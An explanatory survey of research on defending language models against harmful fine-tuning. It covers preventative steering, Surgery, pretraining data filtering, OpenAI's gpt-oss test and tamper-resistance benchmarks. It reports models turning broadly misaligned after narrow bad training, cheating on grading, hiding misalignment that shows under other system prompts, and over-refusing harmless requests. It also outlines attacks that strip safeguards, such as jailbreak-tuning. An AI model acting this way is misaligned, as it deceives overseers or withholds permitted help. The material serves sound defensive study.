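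| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Accuracy on the new facts | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | about 6% | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 93% | – |
| With inference-time steering | 37% | Substantially lower |
| With preventative steering | 79% | Preserved |

Preventative steering tripled the share of new facts the model got wrong, from 7% to 21%. Chen and Arditi call the method's side effects minor, which is fair only in comparison with those of inference-time steering.

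They also tried preventative steering on harmless medical data, since a provider may not know which customers' data carries a trait. MMLU scores hardly changed, while sycophancy and hallucination fell from their original levels to about zero. This fits the example, in which steering towards a trait that the data does not teach leaves the model with less of that trait than it had before training.

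Later tests found weaker protection. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on strongly evil answers. Its evil score was 91.7 without a defence and 33.3 with preventative steering at ε = 2. On milder data the score fell from 34.3 to 1.3. Against hallucination, the method lowered the score only from 99.3 to 86.0, and on Qwen3-4B only from 99.2 to 98.5. One possible reason is that Chen and Arditi steered every layer, while Grant and colleagues steered only one. The training data also differed, with true facts in the first experiment and made-up answers in the second.

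Stronger steering gives more protection but also blocks harmless learning. Grant and colleagues rewrote the evil data in capital letters, a style that a selective defence should let the model learn. Without a defence, 99.4% of the model's output was in capitals. The share fell to 50.8% at a steering strength of ε = 2, and at ε = 3 or more the steering prevented nearly all the evil behaviour but also blocked the capitals. A customer whose data combines an unwanted trait with a useful style could therefore lose the style along with the trait.

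### How well the example matches a real model

Grant and colleagues also measured how steering affects the gradient. Ordinary training on evil data initially pushed the activations further along the evil vector. Adding the vector at ε = 2 reversed this push, as in the last row of the example. After training, the steered model's own activations were further from evil than the original model's.

In the example, such a model would have lost the trait, yet the real one still had an evil score of 33.3. A trait must therefore involve more than one direction. In a shorter run without steering, the researchers deleted the part of the gradient along the evil vector, and the model became about as evil (89.6, compared with 90.0). When they reversed that part instead, the score was 0.5. Pushing against a trait can therefore stop it, even though removing the pressure towards it may achieve little. Reversing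 the gradient for longer made the model incoherent, so the second result needs some caution.

The loss also suggests that the original explanation, that steering leaves training less to learn, covers only weak steering. If steering worked only by supplying the trait present in the training data, it should make the evil answers easier to predict and so lower the loss. It did so up to ε = 1, but at ε = 2 the loss was higher than without steering (3.97 against 3.70). Protection nevertheless kept improving, with the evil score falling from 63.3 at ε = 1 to 2.8 at ε = 9.

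Because of this pushback, preventative steering can also reduce a trait the model already has. When Grant and colleagues continued training an already evil model on evil data, its score ended up 61 points lower with steering than without it.

### Narrow bad data and broad misbehaviour

A model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, sometimes misbehaves on unrelated subjects, which is called *emergent misalignment*. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues tested whether steering with an evil vector during training prevents this (*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, 2025). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four sets of subtly harmful answers, then asked general questions and questions on the trained subject. The table shows the share of misaligned answers without and with steering.

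| Training data | General questions | Trained subject |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% → 0.1% | 51.6% → 51.3% |
| Bad legal advice | 25.3% → 1.0% | 22.7% → 3.9% |
| Bad medical advice | 19.8% → 0.2% | 51.7% → 29.7% |
| Bad security advice | 26.3% → 1.8% | 16.8% → 6.2% |

Steering removed 96.6% of the broad misbehaviour on average, and the model's answers became more coherent. Kaczér and colleagues count the drops in the last column as a failure, because they want customers to be able to teach a model a narrow task without side effects. Few providers would mind if a model became worse at learning to give bad legal advice. But the drops are consistent with the capital-letters experiment, in which steering also hindered what the model learned alongside the trait.

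Steering mostly did not affect performance on harmless tasks in ordinary fine-tuning. On questions in Faroese, a language the model hardly knew, accuracy was 48.8% with steering and 41.6% without. However, reinforcement learning on school mathematics raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's accuracy from 66.3% to 90.7% without steering, but accuracy ended at 66.0% with steering and 38.3% with stronger steering. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from answers it writes itself, so the steering vector probably made those answers worse to learn from.

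Kaczér and colleagues prefer to mix harmless examples into the training data, choosing ones that a misaligned model predicts much less accurately than a safe one. Adding 5% of these reduced the broad misbehaviour by 94.3% without hindering the narrow task or reinforcement learning, though the model gave more incoherent answers than with steering.

### Side effects on refusals

These trait scores don't measure whether a steered model still refuses harmful requests. In November 2026, Tang, Murillo and colleagues tested this in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, using the two original models and a larger Qwen. They fine-tuned each model on sycophantic or hallucinated answers while steering at one layer, with strengths from 0 to 3. The table compares the results at strengths 0 and 3.

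| Trait and model | Attack success on HarmBench, no steering → strongest | Trait score, strongest steering |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% → 22.0% | 94.6 |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% → 4.4% | 77.3 |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% → 6.3% | 70.0 |
| Sycophancy, Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2% → 11.9% | 27.9 |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5-7B | 20% → 14% | 59.8 |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5-14B | 48% → 48% | 76.4 |

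Without steering, the trait scores were between 89 and 100. Steering against hallucination thus improved refusals far more than it reduced hallucination. Much of this improvement may be repair, because the hallucination data had badly damaged refusals. With sycophancy, the effects were smaller and the benchmarks gave conflicting results. On the larger Qwen, attack success on HarmBench did not change, but compliance with unsafe requests from XSTest rose from 42% to 59%.

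MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points as the steering strength changed, so a provider who checked only general knowledge would have missed these effects. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences for sycophancy are unreliable, but the drops for hallucination are too large and consistent to be chance.

### Inoculation prompting and use in production

*Inoculation prompting* applies the same idea by adding an instruction to misbehave to the training prompts and leaving it out afterwards. Researchers writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog note that preventative steering can be seen as a variant of it. In tests by Grant and colleagues, however, inoculation left an evil score of 0.9 on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 55.8 for steering, but did much less than steering to reduce a trait that a model already had.

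*Anthropic has a new paper on emergent misalignment* quotes the company as saying that it has started using inoculation prompting, the prompt-based version of preventative steering, to train Claude. The aim is to stop a model that learns to cheat on its grading from becoming misaligned more broadly. There appears to be no similar public statement about preventative steering itself.

Inoculation can also hide misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes versions of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code under an instruction to be evil. This training reduced misalignment on the standard test, but misalignment reappeared under harmless system prompts, including one that asked for honesty. The experiment did not cover steering, but Grant and colleagues found that most of the evil remaining after either defence disappeared when the system prompt differed from the one used in training, so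 a test with only one system prompt could miss it.

### Surgery and attention sinks

*Surgery*, which Liu and colleagues published in February 2026, is also a fine-tuning-stage defence that compares a model's internal behaviour on good and bad text, but it uses attention instead of activations. It is meant to protect against harmful data on a fine-tuning service.

Each layer of a language model has several *attention heads*, which control how much each token draws on the others. Many heads give a large share of their attention to one token, usually the first, regardless of its content. Such a token is an *attention sink*. A head's *sink value* is the average attention that the other tokens give to the sink. Liu and colleagues measure it on harmful requests with harmful answers and again on harmful requests with refusals, and call the difference the *sink divergence*:

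dₕ = sink value of head h on harmful answers − sink value of head h on refusals

They suggest that heads with a positive divergence are the ones that learn harmful behaviour. Surgery therefore adds a penalty to the customer's loss f(w):

f(w) + λ × average over all heads of ReLU(dₕ)

Suppose a model has two heads. One has sink values of 0.60 on harmful answers and 0.55 on refusals, so its divergence is 0.05. The other has 0.40 and 0.50, so its divergence is −0.10, which ReLU sets to zero. The average is 0.025, and with λ = 300, the usual setting, the penalty is 7.5. Training can lower the penalty only by reducing the first head's divergence.

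The evidence for the hypothesis is weak. In models trained with Lisa, raising the harmful share of the data from zero to a half increased the number of heads with positive divergence only from 553 to 580, out of about a thousand. Disabling heads would be a better test, but the paper gives conflicting results for it. According to the heading and figure caption, disabling heads with positive divergence made the model less harmful, but one sentence in the text gives the opposite result.

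The defence itself did well. In the main tests, the customer's file contained 1,000 examples, 90% school mathematics and 10% harmful, and training could change every weight. Each table cell shows the harmful score, then accuracy in mathematics. The constrained loss protects the first five tokens.

| Fine-tuning method | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.6%; 64.7% | 27.3%; 77.0% | 27.3%; 90.7% |
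| Lisa | 14.8%; 69.5% | 32.2%; 74.9% | 17.2%; 86.4% |
| Constrained loss | 17.6%; 67.6% | 13.7%; 81.7% | 18.3%; 90.2% |
| AsFT | 16.1%; 68.2% | 12.8%; 82.5% | 17.2%; 90.8% |
| Surgery | 8.9%; 68.5% | 8.2%; 77.1% | 11.3%; 89.7% |

Surgery had the lowest harmful score on all three models, and its accuracy was close to or better than that of ordinary fine-tuning. On Llama-3, the harmful score stayed low (9.3%) even when a fifth of the training data was harmful, and on HarmBench requests it fell from 28.8% to 9.5%. Surgery added only 0.05 hours to a run of 0.19 hours.

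It is less clear that Surgery works because of attention sinks. Liu and colleagues also tried basing the same penalty on the size of each head's activations. At its best setting, this gave Llama-3 a harmful score of 9.4% and an accuracy of 69.3%, almost the same as Surgery. On Gemma-2, both the harmful score (11.6% against 8.2%) and accuracy (81.0% against 77.1%) were higher than Surgery's. Penalising almost any internal difference between harmful answers and refusals might give much of the benefit.

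Results depend heavily on the learning rate. At a tenth of the usual rate, Surgery's harmful score on Llama-3 was 1.5%, but its accuracy was 19.4%, compared with 47.7% for ordinary fine-tuning. At ten times the usual rate, its harmful score rose to 23.3% and its accuracy fell to 6.2%. Accuracy also collapsed for most of the other methods at that rate, but AsFT kept an accuracy of 71.7% with a harmful score of 19.3%.

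The experiments did not measure over-refusal. In one of the paper's examples of success, the model took "How can I crack a game?" as a request for help with cheating and refused to answer.

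## Deep Ignorance: removing dangerous knowledge before training

Nearly all the defences so far start with a model that has already learned whatever its training data contained. *Pretraining data filtering* removes dangerous material before training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tried this with text related to biological threats, on the reasoning that attackers would find it much harder to get harmful behaviour out of a model that had never learned the relevant facts. The method suits open-weight models because it doesn't depend on anyone's cooperation after release.

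The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were web text, and the last 50 billion were a mixture richer in science and instructions. They trained one model on all the data and the others on filtered data, repeating a little of it to reach the same total. The models otherwise had the same design and settings, so differences in their knowledge should come mostly from the filter.

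### A keyword list and a classifier

The web text alone came to about 410 million documents, so the first stage of the filter is a simple word search. The researchers used a language model to extract technical terms from some 15,000 scientific papers on threat-related biology, and kept 6,178 that are fairly specific to the subject. The search flags any document with at least two of these terms. About 91.6% of the web documents passed without further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier checks the flagged documents, and those it classifies as harmless go back into the training data.

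The *strong filter* skips the classifier and removes everything the search flags, which was 8.42% of the web documents and 9.36% of the final mixture. The *weak filter* treats the web text the same way but uses the classifier on the final mixture, and removed 4.96% of that mixture. Running both stages on all the data took 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

The keyword list is deliberately crude. On a set of labelled documents, it caught 98% of the relevant ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. That share was probably much lower on the web, where such material is rarer. One version of the filter removed a flagged document only if the classifier gave it at least a 50% chance of being relevant, which removed 0.94% of the web text. By that standard, about eight in nine of the documents the strong filter discarded were harmless.

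### What the filtered models knew

To measure what the models had learned, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. A model can beat the 25% expected from random guessing without knowing any biology, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. Three other language models all answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly when shown only the options. The researchers removed those questions. They also made a harder version that never shows the options together and instead checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question.

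| Filter | WMDP-Bio, options shown | WMDP-Bio, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages on all data | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden. They kept about half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing when the options were shown, which may reflect general biology knowledge or shortcuts that the researchers had not found. Extra practice with multiple-choice questions raised the filtered and unfiltered models' scores by the same two points, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain the filtered models' lower scores.

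The filters did little damage to general ability. The weak filter seems to have improved it, but nearly all of the gain comes from one test, predicting the last word of a passage, where scores varied widely between models.

A more serious limitation is that the unfiltered model had little dangerous knowledge to remove. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is only slightly larger but trained on far more data, scored 64.6% on the version with the options shown. It is uncertain whether the same filter would work as well on a model that learns more from each training document.

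### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which scrambles the activations behind harmful text, and with circuit breaking plus latent adversarial training, which disturbs activations during training. Before any tampering, all three worked about equally well. Circuit breaking did better when the model could see the answer options, and filtering did better when it could not.

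The filtered models resisted fine-tuning better than the models with circuit breakers. The researchers trained each model for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of paper the filter had removed, in two runs with full-parameter fine-tuning and two with LoRA. The models with circuit breakers returned to the unfiltered model's level after a small part of this training. The filtered models also improved, but they ended with less of the dangerous knowledge than the unfiltered model had before fine-tuning. The researchers estimate that filtering gave more than ten times the resistance of earlier methods applied after pretraining.

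The difference was even clearer with benign fine-tuning. Training on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. Circuit breaking blocks knowledge that is still in the weights, so any training that disturbs the block can bring the knowledge back. A filtered model would have to learn the missing facts from the new training data, and these articles did not contain them.

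EleutherAI, which led the project, describes this as resistance rather than robustness. In *Deep Ignorance*, its account of the work, it writes that it does not expect filtering to survive unlimited training on good data, but hopes to hold back people who have little data. Computation is not much of an obstacle. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such fine-tuning run costs about $50 if the attacker already has a suitable dataset and the skill to use it.

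O'Brien and colleagues think the dataset would be the harder part. They point out that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and that truly dangerous material should be harder to collect than this relatively harmless stand-in. The comparison is loose because that sum also covers writing test questions, and the papers in the datasets were already public. Filtering therefore seems most useful against people without expertise and customers who might restore dangerous knowledge by accident.

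### Information supplied in the prompt

A model does not need to have learned a fact if the prompt supplies it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, then asked each question with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the summary, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when they were given it.

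Circuit breaking makes it harder for a model to use dangerous knowledge that someone else supplies, because it responds to the subject of the text, whatever its source. Models with circuit breakers did badly even when the text they were given contained the answer. Circuit breaking therefore complements filtering, which withholds the knowledge during training. Models with both defences also resisted manipulated activations and prompts full of worked examples better than models with filtering alone.

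Fine-tuning easily removes the circuit breakers from the combined defence, leaving only the filter, which doesn't stop a model from using information supplied to it. When the researchers combined fine-tuning with supplied information, every model failed, including those with all the defences. They add that someone who can look up the right paper may gain little from having a model read it to them. This is reassuring when the danger lies in a single fact, but less so when a capable model can find, compare and apply many papers.

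For a closed model, the same weakness can be useful. A provider could keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights and store it in a separate database that the model can search only in trusted users' sessions.

### Training on false information

O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether training a filtered model on false information would help more than filtering alone. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the threat-related papers in two ways. One version contained errors that a non-expert would not notice, and the other replaced most of the content with garbled school-level cell biology. They then mixed these documents into the last stage of the filtered model's training.

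The attempt failed. On multiple-choice questions, fine-tuning attacks took slightly longer to work, but in most other tests the false documents had no effect or raised the model's score. The higher scores surprised the researchers, because false statements should not teach correct answers. They suspect that the documents made the model more familiar with the subject's vocabulary, and so better at guessing. They had also altered each document separately, so the errors did not form a consistent false account that a model could learn.

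### Harms that filtering can and cannot address

Filtering seems to work on precise knowledge that appears in relatively few documents, but much less well on *propensities*, such as a rude tone or a willingness to go along with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested two existing models with 1.7 billion weights each, one of which Maini and colleagues had trained on data filtered for toxic and otherwise harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into compliance than the unfiltered one, and it was much more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of compliance. A model can learn to be rude or obliging without any special facts, so plenty of examples remain after the worst are removed. Removing them may also leave the model less able to recognise what it should refuse. These models were small, and O'Brien and colleagues warn against assuming that the result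 holds for large ones.

A third difficulty is that dangerous tasks may depend on general skills. When OpenAI trained its open-weight model gpt-oss to solve hacking exercises, most of the remaining failures had little to do with security: the model mismanaged its time, misused its tools or gave up too early. If general competence limits a model's hacking, a developer could not filter out the skills it needs without making the model worse at its other work.

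Filtering also blocks legitimate uses of the same knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) suggests offering a filtered model to the public and an unfiltered one to trusted users.

### Filtering at different scales

In 2026, several groups studied how filtering changes as models grow, although all their models were smaller than those of O'Brien and colleagues. Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. They tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving knowledge of biology. They compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical words and phrases in them.

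*Compute slowdown* measures the effect of filtering. If an unfiltered model could match the filtered one on medical text with a thirtieth of the training computation, the slowdown is 30. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with word-level filtering, and it grew with model size under both methods. Word-level filtering also reduced biology ability less for the same loss of medical ability, because it keeps the harmless parts of a mixed document.

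Rathi and Radford found that a model can still learn to refuse questions on a subject removed from its training data by one form of word-level filtering. After training to refuse health questions, the filtered model refused them twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable rise in refusals of other questions. They suggest that the model only has to distinguish familiar text from unfamiliar text. The model with document filtering learned this distinction poorly and refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

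These trends may not continue. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few passages that filtering misses, or from a handful of examples in the prompt.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the tests to models with 5 billion weights and again found that filtering affected the removed subjects more in larger models, while other abilities changed little. They also propose a way to offer several versions of a model with less training compute. Each layer gets a small extra module for each sensitive subject, and training directs most of what the model learns about that subject into its modules, which can be deleted to remove the ability. With four subjects, one training run replaced five separately filtered models. The removed ability was about as hard to restore as after filtering,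 but that test used only around half a million tokens of fine-tuning, far less than a determined attacker could use.

Maiwald and colleagues studied models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Developers often leave viral proteins out of these models' training data for safety. In models with up to 3 billion weights, this made predictions about viral proteins worse and barely affected predictions about other proteins, and the gap widened with model size. Most of the loss, however, came from a single family of viruses. Restoring the largest model's performance cost at most about $80 in computation. The cost rose with model size, but it was so low that it would deter hardly anyone who had the sequences.

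### Pushing knowledge away during pretraining

Filtering gives a model no instruction about the missing subject. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, add one. They remove the most medical fifth of the training text, then bring some of it back as a negative example. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model takes one step that makes real medical text less probable:

new weights = old weights + step size × gradient of the loss on medical text

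The plus sign reverses ordinary training. Doing this to a finished model tends to damage its general abilities, but here the ordinary training steps in between can repair much of the damage as it occurs.

The table gives results for a model with about 1 billion weights. Recovery means predicting medical papers as well as an unfiltered model does. The last two columns show how much the loss on correct answers rose compared with the unfiltered model, so lower is better. RMU is the older unlearning method described earlier, applied here after filtering.

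| Method | Fine-tuning tokens needed for recovery | Loss on general questions | Loss on biology questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | +0.03 | +0.44 |
| Word-level filtering | 0.23 million | +0.12 | +1.01 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | +0.16 | +1.13 |
| Document filtering with suppression (DETER) | 2.09 million | +0.16 | +0.59 |

With suppression, recovering the removed knowledge took about 20 times as much compute as with filtering alone, up from three times in the smallest model, which had 113 million weights. Suppression moderately reduced the model's knowledge of neighbouring biology. It worked better than the false documents, perhaps because it acts directly on the probability of real text instead of relying on the model to learn false claims in its place.

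The absolute numbers are less impressive. Two million tokens is about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. Filtering alone resisted the attack for only 100,000 tokens, compared with some 300 million in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments. The way performance is measured probably explains much of that difference. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style, but it needs the facts to answer exam questions. On medical questions, the suppressed model scored lower than the document-filtered model throughout a longer attack, but by the end it scored no worse than the model with word-level filtering.

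### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested what the model could do once its safeguards had failed. The researchers imagined an attacker with expert staff, good data and a computing budget of several million dollars, who could retrain the model extensively but not build a similar one from scratch.

They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for answering unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero and the model kept its abilities, so they assumed the loss of refusals in the rest of the study. They then trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology, using specialist questions and a web browser, and in cybersecurity, using hacking exercises in a simulated computer environment.

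The main comparison was with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give beginners meaningful help in creating known threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. The two models were about equal on outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio. In cybersecurity, gpt-oss never did better than o3, and neither model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

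The researchers also compared gpt-oss with other open models, since an attacker could use one of those instead. On most of the biology tests, an existing open model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss before its extra training. OpenAI had not given the other models the same training, so they would probably have scored higher with it, and gpt-oss probably adds less risk than the comparison suggests.

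OpenAI reports in the gpt-oss model card that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the fine-tuned model did not reach the "High" threshold. This finding contributed to the decision to publish the weights. The decision therefore did not depend on the model's refusals, which the experiments had shown would not survive fine-tuning. METR (2025), an outside organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the method but did not assess whether the release was wise.

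The study also contains a result that seems to contradict *Deep Ignorance*. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved several other biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. But halving is a much weaker intervention than the keyword list of O'Brien and colleagues, which aimed to catch nearly every relevant document. After halving, a fact that appeared in 200 documents would still appear in about 100, which is probably enough for a model to learn it.

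OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that their capability test used little training data, that better tools might have drawn more out of the model, and that an attacker could try adding back the documents that had been filtered out. They also warn against comparing each release only with existing open models, because a series of small increases in capability could eventually take open models past the threshold. They expected that even small open models might reach it if progress continued, and concluded that safe releases would then need new methods, including ways to stop people from fine-tuning a model for particular tasks.

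## TamperBench: the defences tested on equal terms

The defences described so far were each tested with their developers' own choice of models, attacks, judges and measures of usefulness, so nobody can rank them just by comparing the papers. TamperBench, published in 2026, runs one set of attacks, tuned to each model, on many open-weight models and several alignment-stage defences. Two earlier rounds of retesting had shown how much the results depend on the test.

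### Reruns of the RepNoise and TAR experiments

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) retested the released versions of RepNoise, which tries to turn harmful activations into noise, and TAR, which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning. They chose these two defences because the developers had clearly stated which attacks each should resist, and they mostly tested them against those attacks.

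Their smallest change was to shuffle the attacker's training examples. The original RepNoise code always presented the examples in the same order, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues changed only the order, running each attack five times with different random shuffles. At the two higher learning rates, the worst of the five runs made the RepNoise model almost as harmful as the undefended one. For TAR, they repeated three attacks meant to recover the model's suppressed knowledge of hazardous biology. TAR's developers had reported that two of these failed completely and that the third raised accuracy to about 45%. In the reruns, the most successful run of each attack exceeded 60%, not far below the original Llama-3. The published figures all lay within the range of the reruns, so they were genuine, but relying on a single run was misleading.

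An attacker can keep trying and needs only one success. If an attack works one time in ten, a researcher who runs it once will probably see the defence hold. But an attacker who runs it five times has a 41% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9⁵), and one who runs it 40 times has a 98.5% chance.

The choice of training software also affected the results. When Qi and colleagues replaced the developers' training code with a widely used standard library, the attacks on both models became more reliable, and RepNoise gave no protection. They traced part of TAR's protection to unstable training. The attacker's first few steps produced very large gradients, which probably damaged the model before it could relearn anything. In runs without this instability, the attacker's loss fell smoothly and the model regained the hazardous knowledge.

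Even the wording around a test question could change the result. The first released TAR model scored no better than guessing in the usual multiple-choice format. Its accuracy rose above 45% when the researchers put the same questions in the model's normal chat format and read the answers from its full replies, so the model had kept some of the knowledge. The second release, which corrected a fault in the training data, no longer had this weakness, but it often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense.

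A wider set of tests showed more damage than TAR's developers had reported. In the second release, accuracy fell from 74.4% to 4.8% on school mathematics and from 54.7% to 21.1% on a programming test, because the model often wrote nonsense when an answer required more than a single letter. It also complied with 18.8% of the harmful requests in HEx-PHI, up from 4.3%. TAR's training against one kind of dangerous knowledge had apparently weakened the model's ordinary refusals.

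Qi and colleagues doubt that either method removes information, although the terms "unlearning" and "removing" suggest that it does. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples largely restored its ability to answer harmful questions, though the examples could not have taught it how. The TAR model's hazardous knowledge also largely returned after fine-tuning on text that TAR's developers had meant the model to retain. The TAR result is weaker evidence because the developers later found that this text included material TAR was meant to block, and Qi and colleagues may have used the uncorrected version.

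They also object to averaging results over attacks. An early version of the TAR paper reported the mean result of 28 attacks on the biology model. Twenty were variations on one method with one dataset, and only two used LoRA, which largely broke the defence. If, for instance, 26 attacks left accuracy at 28% and two raised it to 60%, the mean would be just over 30%. The defence would look almost completely successful, but an attacker would use one of the two attacks that worked.

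### Eight unlearning methods under eleven attacks

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared more methods on a single model. They used eight methods to suppress hazardous biology in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, saving eight versions from each training run, and then tried to recover the knowledge with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering. To rank the methods before any attack, they calculated an *unlearning score*:

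score = (drop in hazardous accuracy − drop in usefulness) / (original hazardous accuracy − accuracy from guessing)

A score of 1 means that the model does no better than guessing on the hazardous subject and has lost none of its usefulness. Circuit breakers lowered hazardous accuracy by 0.44 and the combined measure of usefulness by 0.01, so their score is (0.44 − 0.01) / (0.70 − 0.25) = 0.96. TAR lowered them by 0.42 and 0.38, so its score is 0.09.

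The table shows accuracy on WMDP-Bio before any attack and after the most successful attack of each type. RMU is the older unlearning method described earlier.

| Method | Before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | MT-Bench | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 | 0 |
| Circuit breakers | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 | 0.96 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 | 0.84 |
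| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 | 0.78 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 7.1 | 0.73 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 | 0.09 |

Circuit breakers had the best unlearning score of the eight methods and resisted prompt-based attacks very well. But tampering restored nearly all the unlearned knowledge, and five of the other seven methods did better on that measure. This is consistent with their design, since they were not meant to resist fine-tuning.

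Only TAR withstood brief fine-tuning. One of nine fine-tuning attacks raised its accuracy on hazardous questions by more than ten points, but the model could barely write. Some of that damage probably came from the way Che and colleagues trained their version, because the released TAR model scored 5.3 on MT-Bench in the 2024 retests. For six of the eight methods, a single training step raised accuracy on hazardous questions by more than 25 points. Che and colleagues say that all their fine-tuning attacks took 16 steps or fewer, although their list includes some of 25 and 50. Even the longest of these attacks were tiny compared with the ones TAR's developers had in mind.

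TamperBench also tested nine ready-made versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests. These included models with circuit breakers, latent adversarial training (LAT) and TAR. Attackers could get harmful answers from all of them, most easily by fine-tuning.

Tampering tests are relevant even to closed models, because a developer can use a short fine-tuning run as a cautious estimate of what an unknown jailbreak might bring out, at least for models like those tested. In the unlearning experiments, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of 65 models. It also matched or beat a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute on 60 of them.

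### An attacker who tunes every attack

TamperBench applies the lessons about repetition and settings. Hossain and colleagues assembled nine kinds of tampering for it. Two train the model on harmless text, one with full-parameter fine-tuning and the other with LoRA, to imitate accidental damage. Two more use the same methods to train it on harmful answers, and a fifth trains it on harmful answers in French. Three are forms of *jailbreak-tuning*, which trains a model on harmful examples wrapped in a jailbreak. The last manipulates the input embeddings while the model is answering, without changing the weights.

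An automatic search tries 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of a model with one of the eight fine-tuning attacks, using the results of earlier trials to choose the next combination. The embedding attack uses one fixed combination because each run takes seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning run. The benchmark then discards every trial in which the model's MMLU-Pro score fell by more than 10%, and reports the highest StrongREJECT score among the rest.

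Because the 10% limit is relative to the model's starting score, a model that starts at 45% must still score at least 40.5%, while one that starts at 18% need only score 16.2%. Random guessing scores about 10% on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question. The rule therefore ensures that a tampered model is about as capable as it was before, but not that it is capable enough to be dangerous. This matters when interpreting the post-attack score of a model that the defence had already ruined.

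### Results for 21 models

The main comparison covers 21 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Tampering raised every model's worst-case StrongREJECT score above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90.

One form of jailbreak-tuning was usually the most effective attack, with the highest score on 14 of the 21 models and an average of 0.84. Plain harmful fine-tuning did almost as well, averaging 0.82 when every weight could change and 0.81 with LoRA, so an attacker needs no special technique. The embedding attack was comparatively weak on the larger models.

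Five of the 21 models are defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that the defences' developers released: ReFAT, circuit breakers, contrastive representation learning (CRL), TAR and LAT. Four of them gave little or no protection against malicious tampering. For example, CRL's worst-case score was 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model, and both models averaged 0.85 over the malicious attacks. CRL helped a little against harmless fine-tuning, lowering the average score from 0.35 to 0.26.

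TAR did better, lowering the worst case by 0.12. After malicious tampering, its model still refused 38% of harmful requests on average, compared with 10% for the undefended one. With a second automatic judge, TAR averaged 0.41 over the malicious attacks and the undefended model averaged 0.76. TAR therefore seems to make refusals harder to remove, and the worst-case figure alone understates this.

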